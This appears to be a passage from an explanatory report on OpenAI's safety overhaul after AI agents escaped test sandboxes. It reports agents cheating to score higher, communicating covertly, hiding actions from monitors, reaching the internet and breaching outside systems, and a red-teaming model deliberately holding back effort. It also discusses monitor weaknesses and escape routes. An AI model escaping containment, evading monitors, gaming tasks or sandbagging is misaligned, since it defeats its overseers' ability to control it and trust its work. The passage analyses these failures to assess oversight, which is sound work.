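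OpenAI patched software, tightened network restrictions and reported flaws to the maintainers of the affected programs. To address the hidden communication, it added checks to its monitors. These checks make such messages easier to notice but don't prevent them, so somebody still has to act on the alarm, which is the step that failed on 20 September.

One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool used by much web software. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February without knowing it was dangerous, and had not released a new version. Most users therefore went without the fix for months. Brotli has now released updated versions and published a record of the flaw, so this part of OpenAI's red teaming also protected people outside the company.

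OpenAI concluded overall that its agents had found no easy way onto the internet that they could also have hidden from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that took real effort, or easy routes that the monitors would have noticed. The Tribune quotes the company as saying that some of the weaknesses let agents reach the live internet. The absence of easy, hidden routes is a reasonable standard only if the monitors work and people respond quickly.

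### Conditions for starting again

OpenAI resumed training after judging for itself that the tests, the repairs and the improvements to its monitoring and shutdown systems were enough. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the company added that it has reserved computing power for continuous red teaming and made it part of the safety cases used to decide whether frontier training can proceed. It did not give a numerical threshold, such as how many serious weaknesses a round of attacks may reveal before training has to wait.

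OpenAI says it will restore internet access when better safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that OpenAI didn't explain what those improvements would look like. Such a vague condition lets the company revise its requirements as it learns more, but also makes it easier to relax them under pressure if a competitor gets ahead. Competitive pressure may be lower than usual for now, because Anthropic had begun to limit its newest models' access two weeks earlier, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache*.

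In July, during one of UK AISI's own tests, agents from two laboratories acted against real outside systems, and the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests. It named three changes it would make before resuming them: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring, and a review of how it designs the tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October that the institute had made the changes and could resume most of its work. AISI also assessed its own changes, but outsiders could at least compare the result with a list it had published beforehand.

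By 18 November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to use by employees, and another before release. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. OpenAI doesn't present the group's review or the committee's oversight as compulsory, so it isn't clear who would have to agree before a paused run could restart.

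### What outsiders have checked

Most of the outside checking concerned the incident itself. The security firm CrowdStrike helped OpenAI confirm what its models had done in OpenAI's own network and elsewhere. Two AI safety non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, examined how the agents had behaved. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a repost of their report, states that three researchers spent six days in all on OpenAI's premises and looked mostly at the week from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI had planned for two days but invited them back twice when the first data proved too limited.

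METR and Redwood ran a second review, closer to an audit of the safeguards, from 21 July to 11 August. Soni and Mehraj report in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* that one researcher from each organisation could read internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. The two researchers found several vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they have not verified the patches.

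The terms of that review were restrictive. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary from which the company could remove sensitive details. The reviewers could not independently disclose that something had been removed, as they could in some earlier evaluations. They assessed the monitoring as it stood on or before 21 July, so their findings don't describe the expanded system OpenAI now relies on.

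The account of the rebuilt environment, the red teaming during the September pause and the later repairs therefore rests largely on OpenAI's word. The Brotli flaw is a partial exception, since its maintainers confirmed it by publishing a fix. OpenAI has been fairly open about bad news. It has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and under rules it introduced in September, any employee can flag a case of misbehaviour for investigation. Rai reports in *OpenAI tightens AI safety rules as Claude exposes flaws in its systems* that the company intends to disclose some of these cases before it has finished fixing them. If the rule on flagging had existed in May, the team that noticed the agents' messages would have had somewhere to report them, though someone would still have had to decide to do so.

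### Removing the cause or closing the routes

Closing escape routes and removing the cause of escape attempts can both prevent escapes for a while. Suppose agents try to leave the sandbox in 10 of every 1,000 runs, and one attempt in ten succeeds. That gives one escape per 1,000 runs. If engineers close half the remaining routes, the rate might fall to one in 2,000, but the next service they connect could bring the old rate back. If training reduces the attempts from 10 to 1, the rate falls to one in 10,000 even with every route still open. An outsider who hears only that nothing has escaped since October cannot tell whether the laboratory closed routes or reduced attempts.

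OpenAI attributes much of the incident to training and test design. It found that agents cheated to score higher, seldom gave up on tasks they could not solve, communicated without permission and took over one another's goals. Of the 898 tasks in the July test, 198 had not been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. Removing such tasks would be easy and would reduce this behaviour in the next test, but it would do little for a customer who unknowingly gives an agent an impossible job. The more lasting fix is to train models to stop and report that they are stuck.

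Most of the measures OpenAI has described in detail since July (isolation, the offline world, patches and fewer connections) close routes out. Monitoring limits how far an agent gets after it has found a way out. When OpenAI replayed the recorded July activity against its expanded monitors, they raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox, more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. Even a response as slow as the one on 20 September would have come before the breach. But investigators had used the July incident to improve detection of this kind of behaviour, so the replay tested the monitors on a familiar attack. The September case is better evidence that the monitors work, because nobody had chosen it in advance.

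OpenAI also says it now applies its alignment training, which aims to make models behave as intended, at more stages. The evidence that this works is mixed. GPT-6 Astra kept to its authorised target far better than GPT-5.6 Sol had, which suggests that training can reduce attempts to go beyond it. But a research model then reached the internet in September, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it did not reliably stay within its scope, which suggests that an improvement in one model does not necessarily carry over to the next.

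Two figures would help to settle the question. One is how often each new model tries to leave its limits on difficult or impossible tasks, counting failed attempts, in environments it hasn't met in training. If that rate stays low from one model to the next, the cause is probably shrinking. The other is what each round of red teaming finds for the same effort. If rounds keep finding new kinds of weakness, that would suggest engineers are still closing routes one at a time. Such counts also depend on attackers trying their best, and *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI found in November that a model it used for red teaming had held back effort, mostly without its monitors detecting it. Outside human testers with the same access as OpenAI's agents and the right to publish their counts could check both figures.
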